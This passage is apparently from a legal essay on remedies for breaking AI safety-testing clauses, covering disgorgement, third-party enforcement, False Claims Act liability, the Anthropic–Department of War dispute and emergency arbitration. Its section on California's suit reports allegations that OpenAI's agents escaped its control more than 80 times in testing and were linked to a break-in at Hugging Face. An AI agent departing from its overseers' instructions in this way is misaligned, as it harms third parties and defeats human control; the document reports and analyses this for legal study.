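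In February 2015 the Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7m for Kansas's losses and another $1.8m as partial disgorgement of its gains, but declined to issue an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kansas v. Nebraska and Colorado*. Nebraska had objected that courts take profits in private contract cases only after a deliberate breach. The US Supreme Court (2015) replied that it was enough that Nebraska had "recklessly gambled" with Kansas's rights to a scarce natural resource. Nebraska knew there was a substantial risk that it would take too much water and did not set up an adequate system to prevent this, according to ELR's *Kansas v. Nebraska*.

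A developer might break a safety clause in the same way, without deciding to skip the evaluation but also without checking whether it had happened. But a private promisee could not rely on a judge to treat recklessness as the Supreme Court did, because the Court has unusually broad powers in disputes between states and the states' agreement was also federal law.

For private contracts, the main American authority is section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment (2011). It lets a promisee claim the profit from a deliberate breach if damages would not adequately protect what the contract promised. Damages are usually inadequate if they would not buy an equivalent of the promised performance. The promisee has to choose between the profit and damages, whereas Kansas received some of each.

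The bank meets these conditions fairly well. The developer skipped the evaluation to make money, and since the release has already happened, no sum can buy the bank a pre-release evaluation. However, the requirement of a deliberate breach would protect a developer that sincerely misread an ambiguous clause. OpenAI could have raised that defense if a customer had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex.

In an 1891 Louisiana case, New Orleans had paid a private association to fight its fires. After the contract ended, the city learned that the association had saved about $40,000 by keeping fewer men and horses and less hose than it had promised. The city could not show that any fire had done more damage as a result, so the state's supreme court awarded it nothing. Under section 39, the city would have had a good claim to the savings.

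Few courts have applied section 39, and it is uncertain how many would follow it. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Antonin Scalia warned lawyers and judges in the Kansas case not to assume that modern Restatements describe the law rather than revise it.

### Which profits come from the breach

Suppose the model would earn the developer $2bn over its lifetime if released immediately and $1.7bn if released after the six-week evaluation. Section 39 covers only gains the developer would not have made without the breach, so the bank could claim $300m. The Supreme Court, by contrast, took all of Snepp's profits without asking what he would have earned if he had submitted the book.

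The developer would dispute the $300m, perhaps by arguing that most customers who signed up in those six weeks would have signed up later anyway. The bank would look for internal forecasts comparing different launch dates, which a developer considering whether to skip an evaluation would very likely have made. Under the restitution Restatement, the bank would need only a reasonable approximation, and any remaining uncertainty would count against the developer.

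An approval clause could sometimes let the bank claim far more. If the committee had refused consent and would have kept refusing, the developer would have earned nothing from the model without the breach, so the whole $2bn would result from it. A testing clause would not support that claim, because it gives nobody the power to refuse a release.

A developer that spends more than it earns can still gain from a breach. If the breach reduces its loss from $1bn to $700m, it has gained $300m, so the lack of an overall profit should not be a good defense to surrendering that gain. Benefits such as a higher share price or easier fundraising are also gains, but a judge would struggle to determine how much of them came from launching six weeks early.

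### The price of permission

English courts sometimes award negotiating damages, the fee that a promisee could reasonably have charged for waiving its rights. In Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes (1974), a company built houses on land where a covenant restricted building. The breach did not reduce the value of the neighboring estate that benefited from the covenant. The judge refused to order the houses demolished but awarded the estate's owner 5% of the builder's expected profit.

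At the same rate, the AI developer would owe the bank $15m. But the rate is largely guesswork, since any fee between $50,000 and $300m would leave both companies better off.

The UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018) made these awards harder to get. Karen Morris-Garner sold her half of One Step, a business that supported young people leaving care, for £3.15m and promised not to compete for three years. A rival company that she had helped to set up began trading eight months later, and its owners sold it in 2010 for £12.8m. One Step's experts put its losses at £3.4m to £4.6m and the fee for waiving the promise at £5.6m to £6.3m.

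The lower courts allowed One Step to claim the fee, partly because its losses were hard to prove. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for a judge to measure the actual loss. Lord Reed explained that the fee is a proper measure only when the breach takes away something like a valuable asset, such as the right to control the use of land, intellectual property or confidential information. Although One Step's losses were difficult to calculate, they were ordinary lost profits, which courts regularly calculate.

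The bank would probably fail for the same reason. Its interest in the evaluation is financial, and if it cannot show a financial loss, an English judge would normally conclude that there was none. Its best counterargument is a case about Jimi Hendrix's early recordings, in which the copyright owner licensed some recordings it had agreed not to license. The Court of Appeal awarded a reasonable fee in 2003, and Lord Reed accepted the result because the agreement gave Hendrix's side a valuable right to control how the company used its copyright. A testing clause also restricts how a developer can use its own intellectual property, but there is an established market in licenses for recordings and none in permission to skip safety tests.

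The bank has a better chance if it asks for the fee in place of an injunction. English judges can award damages instead of an injunction if they had the power to grant one when the case began, and they can base the amount on the value of the promisee's consent. The bank would therefore need to sue before the developer published any weights. With a hosted model, it could sue later, as long as a judge could still order the developer to switch the model off.

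Lord Sumption, who wrote separately in the One Step case, thought a reasonable claimant would not ask for more than it expected to lose. If a judge took that view, the bank's fee would be about $50,000.

### Which award would deter the developer

The table compares these awards with the $300m the developer gains by skipping the evaluation. The fourth row treats the $5m cost of the evaluation as the loss and adds disgorgement in the same proportion as in the Kansas case.

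| Award | Amount | Gain the developer keeps | Bank's chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed sum of $20m | $20m | $280m | Fair in the United States, good in England |
| Agreed sum of $300m | $300m | None | Poor |
| All profit from the breach | $300m | None | Poor |
| Damages plus partial disgorgement | $7.4m | $292.6m | Poor |
| Negotiating damages at 5% | $15m | $285m | Poor, unless in place of an injunction |

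The bank would most likely get the $20m, which would not deter the developer from skipping a six-week evaluation but could prevent smaller breaches. Each day's delay costs the developer about $7m, so if it would owe $20m for releasing early, it would wait two more days for the report, but not three weeks.

If 15 customers each had a $20m clause, the developer would owe $300m for a single untested release. A judge would compare each sum with that customer's own interest, so the total would not make any one clause a penalty. Enough customers would have to want the clause when they signed, but they would not have to sue together.

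Skipping the evaluation would be unprofitable for the developer only if the award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it were more than $300m. If that chance is one in two, the award has to exceed $600m, which is more than the developer's whole gain from the breach. American courts do not award punitive damages for breach of contract alone, so the bank could not get the extra $300m that way. The bank can do more to increase the chance of payment, mainly by making sure it learns of a breach.

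### Paying a promisee that lost nothing

If no accident happens, a bank that receives $300m makes more from the breach than it pays for two years of access. Critics object that this punishes the developer and overpays the bank. The prospect of so much money could also lead the bank to insist on a clause that the developer is likely to break unintentionally, or to stay silent about a missing evaluation until after the release.

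Economists would add that an award of the full $300m removes any reason to release the model early, even if the early release would do more good than harm. An award of $100m, equal to the expected loss to everyone combined, would make the developer take the added risk into account but still let it release the model early.

The objection is strongest when the size of the risk is known, but nobody knows it reliably before the evaluation, so $100m could easily be far too low. To take away the profit, a judge needs to know only what the developer gained, and the developer's own records are likely to contain much of that information. The developer can also easily avoid the award by paying $5m and waiting six weeks, or by asking the bank for a waiver.

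Taking the profit is also less harsh than most punishments, because it leaves the developer about where it would have been if it had kept its promise. The objection that the award overpays the bank is more persuasive, but refusing the award for that reason would leave the $300m with the developer, which has an even weaker claim to it.

The parties could reduce the windfall by agreeing that most of what the bank recovers above its own losses and legal costs goes to a fund for accident victims or safety research. The bank should keep some of the surplus, because otherwise it has little reason to spend years in court. The US False Claims Act similarly gives private people who sue on the government's behalf a share of the money recovered. A 20% share would leave the bank with up to $60m, which should be enough to make it sue.

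## Who else can sue: the public, attorneys general and governments

A bank that expects to lose only $50,000 from the skipped evaluation may decide not to sue. The people who bear nearly all the risk have a better reason to sue, but most of them will never have heard of the contract. Whether they can enforce it depends mainly on what the bank and the developer intended when they signed it.

### When outsiders can enforce a contract

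American courts have let some outsiders enforce contracts since Lawrence v. Fox (1859). Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay it to Lawrence, whom Holly owed the same amount. When Fox didn't pay, New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him, although Lawrence had taken no part in the deal.

Under section 302 of the Restatement, someone like Lawrence is an intended beneficiary. Outsiders qualify if giving them a right to performance would carry out the parties' intention. Performance must also either pay a debt that the promisee owes them or give them a benefit that the promisee intends them to have. Anyone else who would gain from performance is an incidental beneficiary and has no claim. In one of the Restatement's examples, a landowner hires a builder to put up an expensive building that would make a neighbor's land more valuable. If the builder never starts, the neighbor can't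 sue.

The bank's testing clause would make the public safer, and the bank may have wanted that. But a developer that charges $200m is very unlikely to have agreed that everyone hurt in a $100bn accident could sue it.

California's highest court set out a stricter version of the test in Goonewardene v. ADP (2019). An employee claimed that ADP, her employer's payroll company, had miscalculated her wages, and she sued on the employer's contract with ADP. The court required her to show that she would benefit from the contract, that benefiting her was one of the parties' motivating purposes, and that letting her sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. She lost because the employer had hired ADP mainly for its own benefit. A member of the public suing on the bank's contract might meet the purpose requirement, but would struggle to show that either company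 expected the lawsuit.

The rule for contracts with a government is usually less generous to the public than the rule for other contracts. Under section 313 of the Restatement, a company that promises a government to do something for the public is not liable to individual members of the public for the consequences of failing, unless the contract provides for that liability. The company may also be liable if the government is itself liable to the injured person and a direct suit against the company would be consistent with the contract and the law authorizing it.

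In Moch v. Rensselaer Water (1928), a water company had promised a city in New York State to supply its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the company allegedly failed to provide enough water, and the fire destroyed Moch's warehouse. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Moch could not sue on the city's contract, because he thought it improbable that the company had meant to take on such a crushing liability to every resident. An AI developer would make the same argument after an accident. Injured people might still have a tort claim, but they would have to prove it without relying on the contract.

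Outsiders have no better claim under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, because its terms "shall apply only to the Parties" (paragraph 23). Members of the public can ask him to enforce it. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked him to evaluate whether the OpenAI Foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum sufficiently protect the charity's assets. California law also lets him authorize a private person to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, but he can refuse.

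### Doe v. Wal-Mart and Astra v. Santa Clara County

In Doe v. Wal-Mart (2009), workers at factories in China, Bangladesh, Nicaragua and elsewhere tried to enforce Wal-Mart's contracts with its suppliers. The contracts included a code of conduct that required suppliers to obey local labor laws and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect the factories. The workers alleged that their employers ignored the code and that Wal-Mart did little to check. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case. The suppliers had promised Wal-Mart that they would follow the code, but Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect and had not promised anyone that it would.

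The decision would protect a bank that had a right to see the evaluator's report but never asked for it. It would help the developer less, because the developer did make a promise. The developer would have to rely on the question of intention instead, and would probably still win.

Astra USA v. Santa Clara County (2011) is a bigger obstacle for the public. A federal statute limits what drugmakers can charge clinics and hospitals that serve many poor patients. Each participating drugmaker signs a standard agreement with the federal health department to respect the limit. Santa Clara County, which runs some of these facilities, sued Astra and other companies for overcharging. The agreement was meant to help buyers like the county, and the Ninth Circuit allowed the case to proceed.

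The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The agreements had no negotiated terms and repeated the drugmakers' duties under the statute. Congress had left enforcement to the health department and given the clinics no right to sue. A suit to enforce the agreements would in effect have been a suit to enforce the statute, so the county could not bring it.

An AI contract could easily have the same problem. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1m per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue for them. If a state agency's contract just required the developer to comply with SB 53, a court that followed Astra would not let a member of the public enforce the contract. The argument from Astra would be weaker against a clause the parties had negotiated themselves, such as a promise to wait for an evaluator's report, because no statute requires the developer to wait.

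A clause that fixes the damages owed to the promisee can also weaken an outsider's claim. In Martinez v. Socoma (1974), companies had taken federal money and promised to train and employ jobless residents of East Los Angeles. California's highest court held that residents who alleged the companies had broken this promise could not sue, partly because the contracts already fixed what the companies would owe the government for a breach. A developer could use the bank's $20m liquidated damages clause in the same way, as evidence that the parties had agreed on the full amount owed for a breach and who would receive it.

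### Giving an outsider the right to sue

English law generally did not let outsiders enforce a contract until Parliament passed the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can now enforce a term if the contract says so. An outsider can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless it appears that the parties did not intend this. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist when the parties sign, so a contract could protect an organization founded later.

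Under the Act, a judge first asks whether the contract benefits the third party, then whether the contracting parties meant to rule out a lawsuit by that third party. In Nisshin Shipping v Cleaves (2003), shipowners had agreed with charterers to pay a broker's commission. The contracts did not mention whether the broker could sue, and the judge allowed it to. An American judge would instead look for evidence that the parties meant to give the broker a right.

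The difference would not help the public much with the bank's testing clause, because a promise to wait for a report doesn't purport to benefit anyone in particular. English lawyers also routinely exclude the Act with a standard sentence, and American contracts often contain a similar one denying rights to outsiders.

The parties can easily confer a right if they want to. The bank could add something like this:

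> The parties intend the Monitor to have the right to enforce the testing and notice clauses in its own name. The developer will send the Monitor every notice it sends the bank. The Monitor may ask for an order requiring performance or forbidding a release, but not for damages. The parties may not amend, waive or settle claims under these clauses without the Monitor's written consent. No other person outside this contract may enforce it.

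The Monitor would be a named nonprofit with some expertise in AI. The developer is far more likely to accept one claimant that can't ask for damages than to risk claims from the whole public. The sentence about consent means the developer could not pay the bank $100m to drop the matter, which deals with the problem Lord Hoffmann identified in the supermarket case. Without that sentence, the parties could usually change the clause until the Monitor had accepted the right or relied on it. The Restatement and the English Act have broadly similar rules on this.

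The Monitor would have some advantages over the bank in court. It buys nothing from the developer, so money would be a poor substitute for the evaluation, and it has no commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developer. But it might not be able to afford the bond, so the contract should cap the bond or provide money for it. A federal judge might also doubt that an organization with no loss of its own can sue, so the contract should send these disputes to a state court.

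### California v. OpenAI

An attorney general doesn't need a contract to sue a developer. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under California's Unfair Competition Law.

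California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state can use those assurances as evidence of deception, even though nobody could have enforced them as a contract.

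A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret because the incidents may have ranged from trivial to serious. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to provide details of all of them.

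In the complaint's caption, California asks for abatement (removing the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Barmann wrote that the state was seeking monetary damages, but civil penalties differ from damages because they don't depend on proof of loss.

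These remedies can be larger than a contract claim would probably allow. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and a judge may count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A penalty of that size would cancel the $300m that the developer in the bank's case gains by skipping the evaluation. Since 2024, a state statute has also let the Attorney General seek disgorgement in unfair competition cases, which avoids the doubts about disgorgement for breach of contract.

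Nuisance cases can also produce large payments, but they can take many years. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305m toward removing lead paint from California homes, in a case that began in 2000.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. A problem shared by other labs may be a reason to regulate the whole industry, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The new safeguards could matter more, because a judge may see less need for an injunction if they work.

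The caption cites only statutes, and press reports do not mention a claim for breach of OpenAI's 2025 memorandum. Bonta had good reasons to prefer the statutes, which apply to both defendants, whereas only the nonprofit signed the memorandum. The safety committee's express power to halt a release is also of little use against harm during testing.

The term most relevant to the July incident is paragraph 12, in which OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". It covers the development of AI as well as its deployment, so it applies to testing. But OpenAI did take some measures, and the paragraph sets no standard for judging them. Even if Bonta proved a breach, he would be less likely to win a temporary order or a large award than under the statutes.

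The Attorney General lost little by relying on the statutes. In paragraph 28 of the memorandum, he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so OpenAI can't easily argue that he gave up his ordinary powers. He may also be able to raise the memorandum later.

The investigation suggests a contractual right to information is weak too. Paragraph 18 promises the Attorney General's office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations in connection with regular meetings. At the end of September 2026, the Attorney General served a subpoena instead, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A judge can order a company to obey a subpoena, but the Attorney General's complaint describes the response to his subpoenas as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

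Private plaintiffs, such as the four nonprofits suing AI companies in San Francisco, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, but Attorney General Bonta does not have to show any loss.

### The United States as a customer

A government that buys AI models can include safety clauses in its contracts, and it has remedies that the bank lacks. Nearly every federal contract lets the government terminate for its own convenience, without proving a breach. Courts have read this right into contracts that left it out, following a 1963 decision about a canceled housing project at an army base. The contractor gets paid for the work it has done and for the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit it expected to earn.

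A federal agency in the bank's place could therefore end the contract without risking a $50m claim for the developer's lost profit, unless the agency had acted in bad faith. But losing the agency's fees would deter the developer no more than losing the bank's fees would.

The False Claims Act gives the government a stronger remedy. Congress passed it in 1863 to deal with suppliers who cheated the Union army. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim that ranged from $14,308 to $28,619 in 2025. A company acts knowingly if it deliberately ignores the truth or recklessly disregards it, so a developer can't protect itself by choosing not to find out whether the evaluation happened.

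The government needs a false statement, not just a breach of contract. The easiest case is an express false certification. If the developer sends an invoice stating that the evaluator has reported, knowing that it hasn't, the invoice is a false claim.

The government can sometimes rely on an implied certification when the invoice doesn't mention the evaluation. Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016) concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required licenses and supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for specific kinds of therapy and staff. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be a misleading half-truth if it omits the clinic's failure to meet an important requirement. A developer would run a similar risk by billing for "access to an evaluated model," but might not if the invoice said only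 "access, March."

The requirement must also be material, meaning that it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. The Court called this standard demanding in Escobar. The government can't make a requirement material just by calling it a condition of payment, and paying in full while knowing about the violation is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that learns of a skipped evaluation and keeps paying because its staff like the model could lose its claim.

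An ambiguous clause would protect a developer only if it honestly believed it was complying. In a 2023 case about the pharmacy prices that SuperValu reported, the Supreme Court held that a company's knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what it actually believed when it submitted the claim. If a developer's own staff thought the framework required more safeguards, its lawyers could not defend it later by offering another reasonable reading.

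The Justice Department has settled several cases about cybersecurity promises, though it has not announced a settlement over a skipped AI evaluation. In one of them, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6m. It had reported a score of 104 for its security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served a subpoena. A developer that reported a favorable safety score and then ignored a worse one from its evaluator would be in a similar position.

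How much a developer would owe depends heavily on how a judge measures the government's loss. Suppose the agency's developer skips the evaluation with a year left on the contract, then sends 12 monthly invoices, totaling $100m, that each falsely certify the evaluation was done.

| Government's loss | Three times the loss | Penalties on 12 invoices | Gain the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing provable | $0 | $0.2m–$0.3m | Nearly $300m |
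| Cost of the evaluation, $5m | $15m | $0.2m–$0.3m | About $285m |
| All fees paid after the breach, $100m | $300m | $0.2m–$0.3m | None |

Courts have counted the full amount paid as the loss when the government got nothing of value. The developer would reply that the agency had a working model all year, and would cite a 2010 ruling to keep the loss near $5m. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington threw out an award against SAIC, a contractor that had hidden conflicts of interest from the nuclear regulator, because the trial judge had told jurors not to consider the value of its work.

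The Act also helps the government get evidence, because a private person who knows of the fraud can sue on its behalf and normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. An engineer who knew that the developer had faked a certificate would have a strong incentive to report it. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held these private suits unconstitutional, though most other courts have upheld them.

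Such cases usually take years, so they would not stop a release. The Act also protects only government money. If a developer lets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test a model for free and then misleads it, there may be no false claim for payment.

### Suing the United States for breaking a promise

The federal government can also be the promisor. It might promise to keep a model's weights confidential while it tests them, or not to use a model for certain purposes. If it breaks such a promise, the developer can usually get only money damages.

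A private party can sue the United States only as far as Congress allows. The Tucker Act of 1887 allows contract claims for money, and the Court of Federal Claims hears nearly all those above $10,000. That court generally can't order the government to perform a contract. The Administrative Procedure Act lets ordinary federal judges order agencies to stop acting unlawfully, unless another statute expressly or implicitly forbids that relief. Courts have long read the Tucker Act as forbidding orders to perform federal contracts.

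The Supreme Court applied this limit in Department of Education v. California (2025). That February, the department ended nearly all its grants under two teacher-training programs. Eight states sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts temporarily ordered the department to keep paying. On April 4 the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. It thought the government would probably show that the judge lacked jurisdiction, because his order enforced a contractual duty to pay money, and claims to enforce such duties belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

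The ruling was interim, but in August 2025 the Court took the same approach to canceled medical research grants. It let a challenge to the policy behind those cancellations stay with an ordinary federal judge.

Lawyers therefore try to base a claim on something other than the contract. Since Megapulse v. Lewis (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington has looked at where the claimed right comes from and what kind of relief the plaintiff wants. A developer would almost certainly fail that test if it asked a judge to hold an agency to a contract term, but it might pass if it claimed that the agency had violated the Constitution.

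### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US military began with promises the customer made to the developer. Defense users of Anthropic's Claude models had to accept a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and could not directly see how the military used the model.

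If the department had broken the restrictions, Anthropic's contract remedies would have been weak. It might never have found out about the breach. The Tucker Act would probably have ruled out a court order to stop, and Anthropic would have had trouble proving that the surveillance of other people had cost it money. Federal contracts also commonly require a contractor to keep performing during a dispute. Anthropic's main leverage was its freedom to refuse new terms.

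In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

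Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. No private customer could put this kind of pressure on a developer. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200m over two years, but the company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions.

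Anthropic sued on March 9. It argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair process, exceeded the President's powers and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. None of its five claims was for breach of contract. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in a related case about a designation under a different statute, and refused to suspend that designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The court gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a conflict than to Anthropic's financial loss.

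On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation violated the statute Hegseth had relied on. She rejected the claim about the President's powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. The appeals court in Washington had not yet issued its final ruling in the related case.

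Lin distinguished between the government's power as a customer and its power as a sovereign. She reasoned that the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, so it could not claim the extra leeway that courts give it when it manages its own contractors. But her decision does not require the department to buy Claude or accept the two restrictions. The government can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose a supplier that asks for no such restrictions.

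## Arbitration of safety disputes

Many commercial contracts send disputes to arbitration, in which one or three private arbitrators make a binding decision in place of a judge. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, American courts must enforce an arbitration clause in almost any commercial contract. If the bank sued anyway, the developer could ask the judge to pause the case until the arbitrators had decided.

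Arbitrators get their authority from the contract, and they can be more inventive with remedies than judges. In Advanced Micro Devices v. Intel (1994), an arbitrator found that Intel had broken an agreement to share chip technology and gave AMD a permanent, royalty-free license to the Intel technology in one of AMD's chips. The contract did not mention that remedy, but the California Supreme Court upheld it because it was rationally connected to the contract and the breach. In the bank's case, an arbitrator might order the developer to give the evaluator early access to its next model.

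The disadvantage is that courts rarely correct an arbitrator's mistakes. A judge can set aside an award for fraud, bias or excess of authority, but not for an ordinary error of law. If an arbitrator misread the testing clause and let the release go ahead, the bank would normally have no appeal. Arbitration is also usually private.

A full arbitration takes too long to stop a release. In Stockholm, 19% of the cases that ended in 2025 under the ordinary rules took six months or less, according to the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Annual Statistics Report 2025* (2026). Choosing the arbitrators alone can take longer than the bank's 14 days' notice. Most large arbitration institutions therefore offer an emergency arbitrator, who can order temporary measures before the full tribunal is formed.

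### An emergency application, step by step

Three widely used sets of rules come from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris, the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC), and the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which handles cross-border cases through its International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR). The AAA's domestic rules, which two American companies would probably use, have an emergency procedure much like the ICDR's.

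Under ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since June 1, the bank would start by emailing an application that describes the dispute, states what order the bank wants and explains why the order can't wait. The bank would attach the contract and pay a fee. It would also have to file its main claim within ten days, or the emergency case would end.

The ICC's president checks that the emergency rules apply and then appoints the arbitrator. SIAC (2025) and ICDR's *Rules and Mediation Procedures* set slightly shorter time limits for this step.

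| Step | ICC | SIAC | ICDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the arbitrator | Normally within 2 days | Within 24 hours, if possible | Within 1 business day |
| Set a timetable | Normally within 2 days of receiving the file | Within 24 hours of appointment | Within 2 business days of appointment |
| Make the order | Within 15 days of receiving the file | Within 14 days of appointment | No fixed deadline |
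| Make a first order without hearing the developer | Allowed, with no fixed deadline | Within 24 hours of appointment | No express provision |

The ICC and SIAC can extend their deadlines for the order. The arbitrator can hold the hearing by video, or decide on written arguments alone if each side has a fair chance to respond. The rules leave the legal test fairly open, but arbitrators usually consider urgency, the likelihood of success and harm that money could not repair, much as a judge would. They can but need not require the bank to provide security, so the bank might avoid the $300m bond that the developer would demand in federal court.

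An ICC emergency order normally binds the parties until the full tribunal issues its final award, although the tribunal can change or cancel it sooner. That would suit the bank, because one order could cover the whole six-week evaluation, whereas a federal restraining order normally expires within four weeks.

The last row of the table matters most for open weights because a developer that learns of an application could publish the weights before the hearing. The ICC now lets an emergency arbitrator forbid a party from frustrating the application, even before that party knows about it. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICC 2026 Rules emergency arbitrations ex parte upgrade*, some ICC arbitrators had already assumed they could make interim orders while an emergency application was pending, but the lack of an express rule caused uncertainty.

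In Singapore, the arbitrator must decide such a request within 24 hours of being appointed, according to Wolters Kluwer's *SIAC Rules 2025*. SIAC says the applicant must then send the other side all the papers within 12 hours of receiving the order. In principle, the bank could have an order two days after applying.

### How often applications succeed

ICC arbitrators made 25 emergency orders in 2025. Fifteen dismissed the application, six granted it in full and four granted it in part (ICC, 2026). Applicants in smaller centers did better. In Stockholm, one applicant won full relief and two won partial relief. The Swiss Arbitration Centre's *Annual Report 2025* lists six requests, of which arbitrators granted four.

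SIAC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 19 applications and 18 acceptances. Acceptance means only that SIAC let the application proceed, and the report does not give the number of applicants who won. SIAC also received four requests for an order without notice and accepted one. In the other three cases, it appointed an arbitrator after all parties had received the application.

These figures cover disputes of every kind, so they are a poor guide to the bank's chances, but the figures on speed are more useful. Stockholm's emergency arbitrators took five days on average to decide, while Hong Kong's took 12.1 days, according to HSF Kramer's *HKIAC publishes 2025 statistics* (2026). If the bank applied nine days before the release, it would get a decision in time at Stockholm's average pace but not at Hong Kong's.

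### Yahoo v. Microsoft

In 2009 Yahoo agreed to move its search advertising onto Microsoft's system so that the two could compete better with Google. They divided the world into 16 markets, and by September 2013 only Taiwan and Hong Kong remained, both of which they had agreed to finish by the end of October. *Yahoo! Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (S.D.N.Y. 2013) describes how Yahoo then tried to stop the move.

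Staff on both sides thought the move was ready. But Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had announced that he would retire, and nobody knew when Microsoft would choose his successor. On September 20, Yahoo told Microsoft that it was pausing the work. Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, first wanted to hear whether Ballmer's successor was committed to the partnership.

Microsoft applied for an emergency arbitrator on September 26. The arbitrator heard ten witnesses, including both chief executives, over two days in early October, and ruled on October 14. He found that Yahoo had broken the contract and that the delay would cause Microsoft irreparable harm. Advertisers' orders, which the companies had already copied to the new system, would go out of date unless the switch followed soon. He ordered Yahoo to use all efforts to finish the switch in Taiwan by October 28 and in Hong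 Kong by November 11.

Yahoo asked a court the next day to set the award aside. Its best argument was that an emergency arbitrator may only preserve the status quo until the full tribunal can decide, whereas this award was permanent in practice because nobody could reverse the move once it was complete. Judge Robert Patterson agreed that the award was "in essence, final," but upheld it. The contract allowed the arbitrator to grant "interim, injunctive or emergency relief," and Patterson read the comma after "interim" to mean that an injunction did not have to be temporary. The contract omitted that comma in one place, but he thought his reading still fitted the clause as a whole better.

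Yahoo also argued that there was no real emergency and that the arbitrator had not applied the proper test for an injunction. Patterson would not reconsider the evidence. Under the precedents he followed, an arbitrator needs only a "barely colorable justification" for the result. Microsoft's lawyers had told him that Yahoo was not obeying the award. He confirmed the award on October 21, a week after the arbitrator issued it and 25 days after Microsoft applied for relief.

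Yahoo took the case to the federal appeals court in New York and argued on November 6 that the arbitrator had no authority to make it finish the move (Russell-Kraft, 2013, *Yahoo Fights Microsoft Ad Arbitration Award In 2nd Circ*). The deadline for Taiwan had passed by then.

The bank would be asking for less than Microsoft got, since an order to wait for an evaluator's report leaves the developer free to release the model later. But Microsoft's contract was more helpful because it let arbitrators order performance even where a court could not, and Yahoo had given up the right to argue that money would be an adequate remedy. The bank should ask for both terms. It would also need a faster arbitrator, because 18 days from application to award is longer than its notice period.

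### Orders that a developer ignores

An arbitrator can't fine or jail anyone for contempt. Parties to an ICC case promise to obey emergency orders, and the full tribunal can later award compensation if one of them doesn't. But the loss from an untested release would be as hard to prove as in any other damages claim. Dutch law is an exception because it lets arbitrators attach a daily penalty to an order, as Dutch judges can.

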